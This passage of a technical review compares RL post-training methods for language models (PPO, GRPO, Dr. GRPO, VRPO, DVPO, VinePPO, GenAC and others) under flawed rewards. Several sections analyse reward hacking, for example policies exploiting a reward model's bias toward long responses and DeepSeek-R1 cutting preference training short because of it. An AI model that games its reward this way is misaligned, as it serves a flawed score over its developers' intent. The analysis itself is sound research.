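| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient at λ = 1, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The methods in the bottom two rows both train a critic, but only PPO bootstraps from it. PPO also clips its updates, but removing only the clipping hardly changed the training reward, so bootstrapping probably explains most of the gap. RLOO's lead is harder to interpret because RLOO uses more responses per prompt.

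GPT-4 wasn't the reward model in training, so these wins don't simply reflect exploitation of the reward model. But the reward model was learned, and the experiment had no matching run with correct rewards, so PPO's deficit could come from critic errors that would have arisen even with perfect scores.

### How GRPO enlarges small score differences

GRPO has no critic either, but its division by the standard deviation of the group's scores can enlarge a reward error without any bootstrapping:

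| Scores of four responses | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −0.005, −0.005, 0.005, 0.005 |

In the top row, two answers might be right and two wrong. In the bottom row, all four might be equally good, with differences of 0.01 that come only from reward-model error. GRPO makes updates of the same size in both cases. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, but this only prevents division by zero.

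The problem is most obvious with a learned reward model, whose continuous scores almost never tie exactly. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 produces many ties, and a group whose responses all score the same contributes nothing to the update.

Checkers make mistakes too, and dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies the rare ones. DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 answers. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong but the checker accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, while a correct answer in a group where half are right gets 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5, so the false positive would count about twice as much as the correct answer, instead of almost four times as much.

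Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because questions that are almost always right or almost always wrong get more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact weight for 0-or-1 scores. If a fraction p of responses to a prompt succeed, GRPO weights a small improvement in p by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

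which is 2 at p = 0.5, about 4 at p = 1/16 and 10 at p = 0.01.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division and uses the score minus the group's mean. In the four-response example, the meaningless differences then produce updates 100 times smaller than those the real differences produce. RLOO's advantage is also the score minus the group's mean, multiplied by the constant k/(k − 1).

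Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so an advantage of −1 gives each token −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Because long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token, the model can drift towards them. Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, so the critic isn't necessarily the cause when responses get longer in a PPO run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, suggests Dr. GRPO for runs in which responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

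Dropping the standard deviation seems to help modestly where researchers have measured its effect separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for expressing uncertainty faithfully by an average of 0.06.

Neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO corrects wrong scores. According to the 2026 derivation, both methods have the same endpoint, a policy that solves every prompt, but differ in how much they weight different prompts during training. If the scores are wrong, "solving" a prompt means scoring well under them, and both methods would reach that endpoint with enough training.

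Dr. GRPO also removes the KL penalty on drift from the starting model, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that a rule-based checker stays accurate however much the policy changes. A learned reward model does not, so a developer who uses one with the whole recipe removes the two biases but also loses a protection against overoptimisation.

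### Published settings

PPO became the standard method for training on human preferences after InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. Yuan and colleagues describe the usual settings as γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, with the critic initialized from the reward model. This value of λ came from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum varies a lot.

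Later recipes for reasoning models moved away from that default in different ways:

| Recipe | Source of the reward | γ | λ for the policy | λ for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on human preferences, usual practice | Learned reward model | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (GRPO) | Rules, plus learned reward models late in training | No discounting | No critic | No critic |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (PPO) | Rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
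| VC-PPO | Rules | 1 | 0.95, with tests from 0.9 to 1 | 1 |
| VAPO | Rules | 1 | Depends on length | 1 |

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and nearly as well at λ = 1. Part of the report's case for GRPO is that it needs no tuning of λ and no memory for a second large model.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept PPO but set λ to 1, so their critic is only a baseline. They sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and made one policy update per batch, which keeps the data strictly on-policy. They also normalised advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. If the two groups in the GRPO table made up a batch, their advantages would be ±1.41 and ±0.014, so the real differences would stay 100 times larger than the meaningless ones.

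VC-PPO, Yuan and colleagues' repaired version of PPO, trains the critic on complete returns but bootstraps when computing the policy's advantages. With the critic's λ set to 1, accuracy on competition problems was 34.3% when the policy's λ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The pure Monte Carlo advantage (λ = 1) did worst here, the opposite of what Ahmadian and colleagues and *DeepSeek-R1* found.

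The results are compatible if they differ because of the critic. Schulman and colleagues' theorem implies that a λ below 1 reduces noise while adding little bias if the critic is accurate, but adds more bias if it isn't. Yuan and colleagues trained their critic in advance, and without that step and the separate λ, ordinary PPO reached only 5.6%. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained on different tasks, short summaries and dialogue, where there may be less noise for bootstrapping to remove.

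Yuan and colleagues' evidence for using separate λ settings for the policy and the critic is less clear than it looks. Their run without separate settings scored the same on three of four measures as their run with the policy's λ at 1. If the two are the same run, the comparison shows how much a noisy policy update lowers scores, not how much bootstrapping the critic does.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reported better results with λ below 1. At those settings, PPO trained stably and shortened responses within about 40 steps, while runs at λ = 1 were unstable or took much longer. The runs used only four to eight training problems, so they are weak evidence about large-scale training.

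*VAPO* (2025), from the same company as VC-PPO, ByteDance, sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The formula is meant to keep bootstrapped estimates from dominating long responses, but it does so only near the end. At either length, the score has a weight of about 37% for a token 5% of the way back from the end, and about two billionths for the first token. Over most of the response, the policy still learns from the critic, so the recipe depends on a well-trained critic. VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, about ten points above the best earlier method without a critic on the same base model.

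Most recent recipes have no critic, so the question doesn't arise. Yang and colleagues report that methods such as GRPO have become the default, and Li and colleagues call GRPO the most widely adopted on-policy algorithm for training with automatically checked answers. A recipe can also use λ without bootstrapping. *GRPO-λ* (2025), for example, uses λ values of 0.98 and 0.99 to spread credit over tokens without a learned critic.

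The popularity of these methods is weak evidence about reward error. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the memory a critic needs and the ease of sampling many responses to one prompt. Nearly all disclosed comparisons of λ on reasoning tasks checked answers with rules, so they measure how critics perform on long responses, not how they perform with a biased reward model.

DeepSeek-R1's later training is the exception because it used learned reward models, for helpfulness and safety. As precautions with the helpfulness model, the developers averaged four judgements per pair with the order of the responses randomised, dropped pairs with small differences, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. They still used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in that stage, because longer training led to reward hacking, their term for overoptimisation. This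 stage also used GRPO, which has no critic, so a critic can't have caused the reward hacking.

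## Language-model experiments: critics and critic-free methods under imperfect rewards

In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with PPO in dialogue training, and GRPO did worse. GRPO has no critic, so it should have done better than PPO if bootstrapping were the main way that a flawed reward model harms a language model.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer phone calls on a user's behalf, using rewards from a reward model they had fitted to 36,000 labelled samples. A separate judge, GPT-4o, then graded the dialogues against a fixed rubric. Each score below is the average of three percentages: how often the assistant completed the task, how well it covered the details of the request, and how fluent and appropriate its replies were. VRPO is the researchers' version of PPO with a modified critic.

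| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with an improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 81.00 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 55.53 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 49.77 | 83.77 |
| End | 36.17 | 40.13 | 47.67 | 83.80 |

Responses grew much longer under both GRPO and PPO, and Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to the policy exploiting the reward model's bias toward longer responses. The average length hardly changed under VRPO.

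GRPO's collapse is another case of overoptimisation without bootstrapping. PPO's scores fell about 50 steps later than GRPO's. PPO had the highest score in the table at step 50, so a developer with a trustworthy judge could have stopped training there and kept a slightly better model than VRPO ever produced. VRPO's scores also declined and ended below where they started.

The paper doesn't give PPO's λ, so it is unclear whether PPO bootstrapped in this experiment. One figure shows PPO's advantages rising towards the end of a correct answer. A λ below 1 could cause this, because a high final score would then reach only the last tokens. But λ = 1 could also cause it if the critic's estimates fall over the course of the response.

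The λ setting is missing, but the result doesn't point to bootstrapping as the cause of the collapse whether λ was 1 or 0.95. If λ was 1, PPO used its critic only as a baseline, so neither method bootstrapped. If λ was 0.95, PPO bootstrapped and lasted longer than the method that didn't. Bootstrapping may still have made PPO's collapse worse, and only a run that varied λ alone could rule that out.

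### How the VRPO critic works

VRPO changes the critic in two ways. The first is an *information bottleneck*. An ordinary critic predicts the return directly from the network's internal features. VRPO first compresses those features into a short list of numbers, adds random noise to each, and predicts the return from the noisy list. A penalty pushes each number towards pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

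$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

before weighting. A number that carries no information (μ = 0, σ = 1) costs nothing, while one that carries a clear signal (μ = 2, σ = 0.1) costs 3.8. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of the return by enough to cover its cost.

The second change trains the critic to predict text as well as returns. The critic keeps a frozen copy of the language model's output layer, and two extra losses train it to predict the next token correctly and confidently. These losses apply to the 80% or so of tokens where the predictions are most uncertain. They are meant to tie the critic's features to the meaning of the text, so that noisy scores influence those features less.

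It isn't obvious why this should prevent overoptimisation. The bottleneck discards features that don't help to predict the score, but it should keep length if the reward model favours long responses. And at λ = 1 a better critic only makes the policy update less noisy, which should make a flaw in the reward model easier to exploit.

There are at least two possible explanations. If λ was below 1, the critic supplied most of the return estimate for early tokens, and a critic that only partly captured the effect of length would have kept some of the length bonus out of their advantages. Bootstrapping would then have protected the policy. Alternatively, VRPO may have changed the policy more slowly, so it was less overoptimised after the same number of steps. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

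The ablations, which used mathematics problems instead of dialogue, don't settle the question either. VRPO averaged 42.4 on four tests with both changes, 39.3 without the bottleneck and 38.5 without the language losses. Plain PPO averaged 39.5, so neither change helped on its own. More than half of VRPO's lead over PPO came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

### Why GRPO collapsed first

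Zhu and colleagues attribute PPO's better early results to its critic. A second paper by an overlapping team gives reason to doubt this. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, ran a similar dialogue experiment with more methods, including Reinforce++, which has no critic and normalises advantages over the whole batch. They trained on fewer kinds of call and tested on five, four of which were new to the policy's reinforcement learning:

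| Method | Critic? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 86.26 |
| GRPO | No | 28.75 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | 56.39 |
| Reinforce++ | No | 83.85 |
| PPO | Yes | 85.20 |
| DVPO | Yes, modified | 86.79 |

Reinforce++ finished within 1.4 points of PPO, so the lack of a critic can't by itself explain why GRPO collapsed. A more likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges tiny score differences. Dr. GRPO, which drops that division, scored almost twice as high as GRPO. It still did badly, perhaps in part because the original recipe also drops the KL penalty.

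These results also depend on when the models were compared, which was after a limited number of steps because some methods deteriorate quickly. PPO scored 85.20 here and 40.13 at the end of the VRPO experiment. The training data differed, but the VRPO table shows that PPO can appear robust at step 50 and perform very poorly at step 200. Reinforce++ might also have collapsed with more training. No method improved much on the starting model, and even DVPO gained only half a point.

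### Training on majority votes

Both papers also tested a different kind of imperfect reward, based on majority voting. A model answered each mathematics or science question several times, its most common answer became the label, and training rewarded responses that matched it. The errors are systematic because if a model makes the same mistake in four answers out of five, that mistake becomes the label and training rewards it every time.

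With these labels, the VRPO experiments found no consistent difference between PPO and GRPO. The rows below average different sets of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Starting model and questions used for training | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate training questions | 21.63 | 33.92 | 41.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the test questions themselves | 24.37 | 23.80 | 25.84 |
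| Llama-3.1-8B, separate training questions | 23.88 | 22.79 | 24.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the test questions themselves | 24.89 | 23.97 | 26.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate training questions | 32.43 | 32.51 | 34.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, separate training questions | 35.19 | 34.55 | 38.14 |

PPO is far ahead in the first row, where GRPO fell well below the starting model's 37.38. Zhu and colleagues attribute that collapse to GRPO's lack of a critic. But GRPO was slightly ahead of PPO with Llama on separate training questions, where only 42% of the labels were correct. Reinforce++ also beat PPO on both Qwen3 models, by 2.1 points on the larger and 0.8 on the smaller.

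VRPO came first in every row, so the critic's design seems to matter more than whether a method uses one. However, VRPO's own developers ran these comparisons. When they repeated VRPO with four random seeds on Qwen3-8B, its average varied by less than half a point.

### Critics that predict a range of returns

DVPO's critic predicts the distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary critic predicts only their average. It represents the distribution with 200 *quantiles*, the values below which given fractions of the returns should fall. Three separate output layers each predict all 200 quantiles, and DVPO averages the three sets. It then applies the usual advantage formula to each quantile and uses the average of the results to update the policy.

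That last step leaves little that is new in the policy update. The advantage formula is linear, so averaging the advantages of 200 quantiles gives the same number as computing one advantage from the average value. The distribution can affect the policy only by changing what the critic learns. DVPO therefore adds several losses that shape the distribution. They compress its lower end to limit the effect of noisy low scores and stretch its upper end to preserve information about unusually good responses.

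The paper compares this with a *worst-case critic*, which takes the lowest of several value estimates for each token. These are average scores over seven tests, after training on majority-vote labels from a starting score of 34.64:

| Method | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic (PPO) | 37.34 | 34.72 |
| Worst-case critic | 36.23 | 35.98 |
| DVPO | 39.63 | 39.70 |
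| No critic (Reinforce++) | 37.72 | 36.65 |

The worst-case critic did better than the ordinary one in one column and worse in the other. In dialogue, its policy often failed to follow the required response format, so Zhu and colleagues report no score for it.

Taking the lower of two estimates helps TD3 because its policy moves towards actions with high estimated values. PPO's critic estimates the value of the text so far and isn't used to choose between tokens, so there is less to correct. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so this pessimism has no average effect on the policy. With λ below 1, the advantage also bootstraps from the estimated value of the following text. A token that leads to text on which the two estimates disagree then gets less credit, which could make the policy less likely to produce unfamiliar text.

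DVPO's gains depend on its extra losses. With quantile prediction alone, DVPO averaged 36.63 after science training, below plain PPO. The full set of losses raised the average by 3 points, and more than half of that gain came from AIME24, a competition with 30 problems.

A consistent bonus for long responses would raise all 200 of DVPO's quantiles by the same amount, so it wouldn't show up in the tails that the method adjusts.

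### How accurate are critics when the reward is right?

A λ below 1 passes the critic's mistakes to the policy, so the harm it does depends on how accurate critics are. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured critics' accuracy on mathematics problems, with a correctness check as the reward. At each step of a solution, they had the policy finish the problem 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the step's true value.

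PPO's critic explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which is good by the usual measure. But for most of training, when given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, it picked the best one barely more often than chance.

Both results can be true because most of the variation in returns is between problems. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 for every step of an easy problem and 0.05 for every step of a hard one explains 81% of the variance in returns, but it can't rank steps within a solution. Most steps change the chance of success very little, so a critic can do well on average without learning which steps change it more.

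The critic's errors also grew in later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorised early steps, which are similar across training examples, and generalised poorly to the more varied later ones.

Bootstrapping didn't cause these errors, since the researchers trained the critic on complete returns and found that λ = 1 worked best among the values they tried from 0.95 to 1. But the results explain why a lower λ can be harmful, because advantages that rely on later value estimates won't distinguish good steps from bad ones if those estimates don't.

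VinePPO removes the critic and estimates values by sampling. The policy generates nine separate continuations from the start of each reasoning step, and their average score is the estimated value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine succeed after it, the advantage is 7/9 − 3/9 = 0.44.

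This has the form of a one-step TD error, but both values are averages of fresh, complete returns, so each step gets its own credit without the bias of a learned estimate. However, the averages are noisy and take more computation. When the chance of success is 50%, an average of nine returns has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24.

VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time, although each update took up to twice as long. PPO at λ = 1 was already unbiased, so the gain came from less noisy credit assignment, not less bias.

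With a flawed grader, the nine continuations would accurately estimate the wrong quantity. If the grader accepted solutions that skip a proof, VinePPO would give high credit to the exact step where a solution skipped it.

### Critics that write out their reasoning

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary critics fail partly because they must compute a value in a single pass through the network. Finding the value of a half-finished solution can require more sequential steps of computation than a network of fixed depth can perform in one pass. The supporting theorem concerns specially constructed problems, so it gives little indication of how often ordinary mathematics problems reach this limit.

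However, their experiments fit the argument. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the results varied widely between seeds.

Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that writes a short analysis before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and the policy's recent success rate. The score, divided by 10, is the value estimate v̂. GenAC learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

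$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2$$

where R is 1 if the finished solution was correct and 0 if not. This encourages honest probabilities. If the true chance of success is 70%, an estimate of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 1 earns only 0.7.

The critic is given information about the policy because a value depends on which model will finish the solution, and a problem that is easy for a strong model may be too hard for the one being trained. GPT-5, a much stronger model, was a poor critic when not trained for the task. Its mean squared error was 0.129 with the information about the policy and 0.164 without it, compared with 0.051 for the trained GenAC critic.

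GenAC was also better at picking the best of several candidate steps:

| Number of candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic does better here than the one in *VinePPO*, but it still fails to identify the best of eight steps four times out of five, compared with two times out of three for GenAC.

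The gains in the final policy were smaller. On six mathematics tests, GRPO averaged 49.96 over three runs and VC-PPO averaged 50.85. A single GenAC run scored 51.90, above the best VC-PPO run at 51.23, but one run isn't enough to tell how much GenAC's score varies. Shan and colleagues describe GRPO and VC-PPO as performing similarly, although every VC-PPO run scored higher than every GRPO run.

GenAC's extra accuracy requires more computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs 2.1 times as much computation as PPO per iteration, and 4.5 times as much as GRPO over the whole of training. They also estimate that VinePPO needs 4.3 times as much as PPO per iteration. Coarser steps would reduce GenAC's computation because the critic would have fewer partial solutions to assess.

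All of these runs used λ = 1, including VC-PPO, whose original recipe bootstrapped the policy's advantages at 0.95. GenAC therefore restores the critic without bootstrapping. Shan and colleagues argue that value models used this way resist reward hacking, since a baseline doesn't change the objective on average. This holds for errors in the critic, which the policy gains nothing by exploiting, but not for errors in the reward. The experiments used only correctness checks as rewards. If a reward model consistently accepted a false step, GenAC's training would penalise it for giving that step a low value, even if its written analysis had found the mistake.

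### Critics with access to the answer

A critic can also use information that the policy doesn't have. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics either a reference answer or the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards, and called these critics *privileged value functions*. Having the answer makes it easier to judge whether a partial solution is on course.

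At λ = 1 this leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, but the response's own final score doesn't. A critic given that score could predict the return perfectly, so every advantage would be R − R = 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task, with two or three random seeds for each setting. The privileged critic gave the highest training reward on all three. An ordinary critic beat GRPO's group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but fell slightly behind it on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. On the program task, the privileged critic beat both with only the other three responses and their rewards as privileged information.

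The largest gain was in Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn. Without the solved grid, a critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to tell whether a move was good.

The rewards were correct in these tests too. Giving the critic a reference answer wouldn't correct a grader's errors. If the grader accepted 30% of wrong answers, a well-trained critic would learn that rate and predict 0.3 for a response heading for a wrong answer. A wrong answer that the grader accepted would then have an advantage of 0.7, so the policy would still learn from the grader's errors.

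The same paper's second method, TETHER, guards against a poor critic with less compute. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the mean score of the other responses. TETHER chooses the weight that makes this average best predict the actual returns, so a poor critic automatically gets less weight. Because those returns are the observed scores, a critic that reproduces the reward model's bias would keep its influence.

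### Off-policy methods and agents that act over many turns

In Sudoku, unlike most of these tasks, the policy acts, gets a response and acts again, as a phone assistant does. Such tasks have real next states, returns that depend on what the other side does, and often large logs of past conversations. These features make bootstrapping and off-policy data more attractive, but also restore the conditions under which they can enlarge a reward error.

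ILQL, which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies implicit Q-learning (IQL) to text. The target for each token is its reward plus the discounted value of the text that follows. As in IQL, the values come only from recorded tokens. To generate text, ILQL takes each token's probability from a model that imitates the data and multiplies it by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. When β = 4, overestimating a token's advantage by 0.3 therefore multiplies its probability relative to other tokens by 3.3.

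Snell and colleagues tested noisy rewards, such as subjective judgements of whether a comment is toxic, where the errors are closer to random than to a consistent bias. Random error can still cause problems for this kind of method because long texts rarely repeat. If the network can't average several scores for similar texts, a response that scored high by chance looks good, and IQL's uneven weighting of errors gives that score extra weight.

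Q-SFT (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) also learns from recorded data, but it stores action values in the model's token probabilities instead of a new output layer. It trains with a weighted form of next-token prediction, which preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. The loss weights include a reward plus the highest estimated value among the next tokens, so the method still bootstraps and takes a maximum, as Q-learning does.

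ArCHer (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) bootstraps between whole messages instead of tokens. An off-policy critic learns the value of each message from the reward and the estimated value of the conversation after the reply. A policy-gradient method then uses that value to score the message's tokens. In a conversation of ten 200-token messages, value passes through ten backups instead of 2,000, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up. The critic still combines the deadly triad of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. Zhou and colleagues reported that ArCHer needed about 100 times less data than existing methods on agent tasks.

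*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) starts from a bootstrapped equation but ends up without bootstrapping. It treats the language model's own raw scores for tokens as action values. The equation for a single token includes the value of the next state. Adding up the equations for a whole response cancels every intermediate value, which leaves the loss

$$\left(V(x) + \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \frac{R}{\beta}\right)^2$$

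where V(x) is the value of the prompt, R is the score of the complete response and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The method can learn from another policy's responses without importance weights, because the best policy makes the loss zero for every response, whoever wrote it. On mathematics problems it did better than PPO and GRPO.

The main experiments with ArCHer, Q-SFT and this last method used the same task rewards for training and evaluation, so they don't measure the effect of a wrong reward. For the trajectory method, the equation gives that effect directly. If the model can fit every response, it ends at the exact KL-penalised policy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues analysed, in which a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward error. This holds regardless of which policy collected the data.
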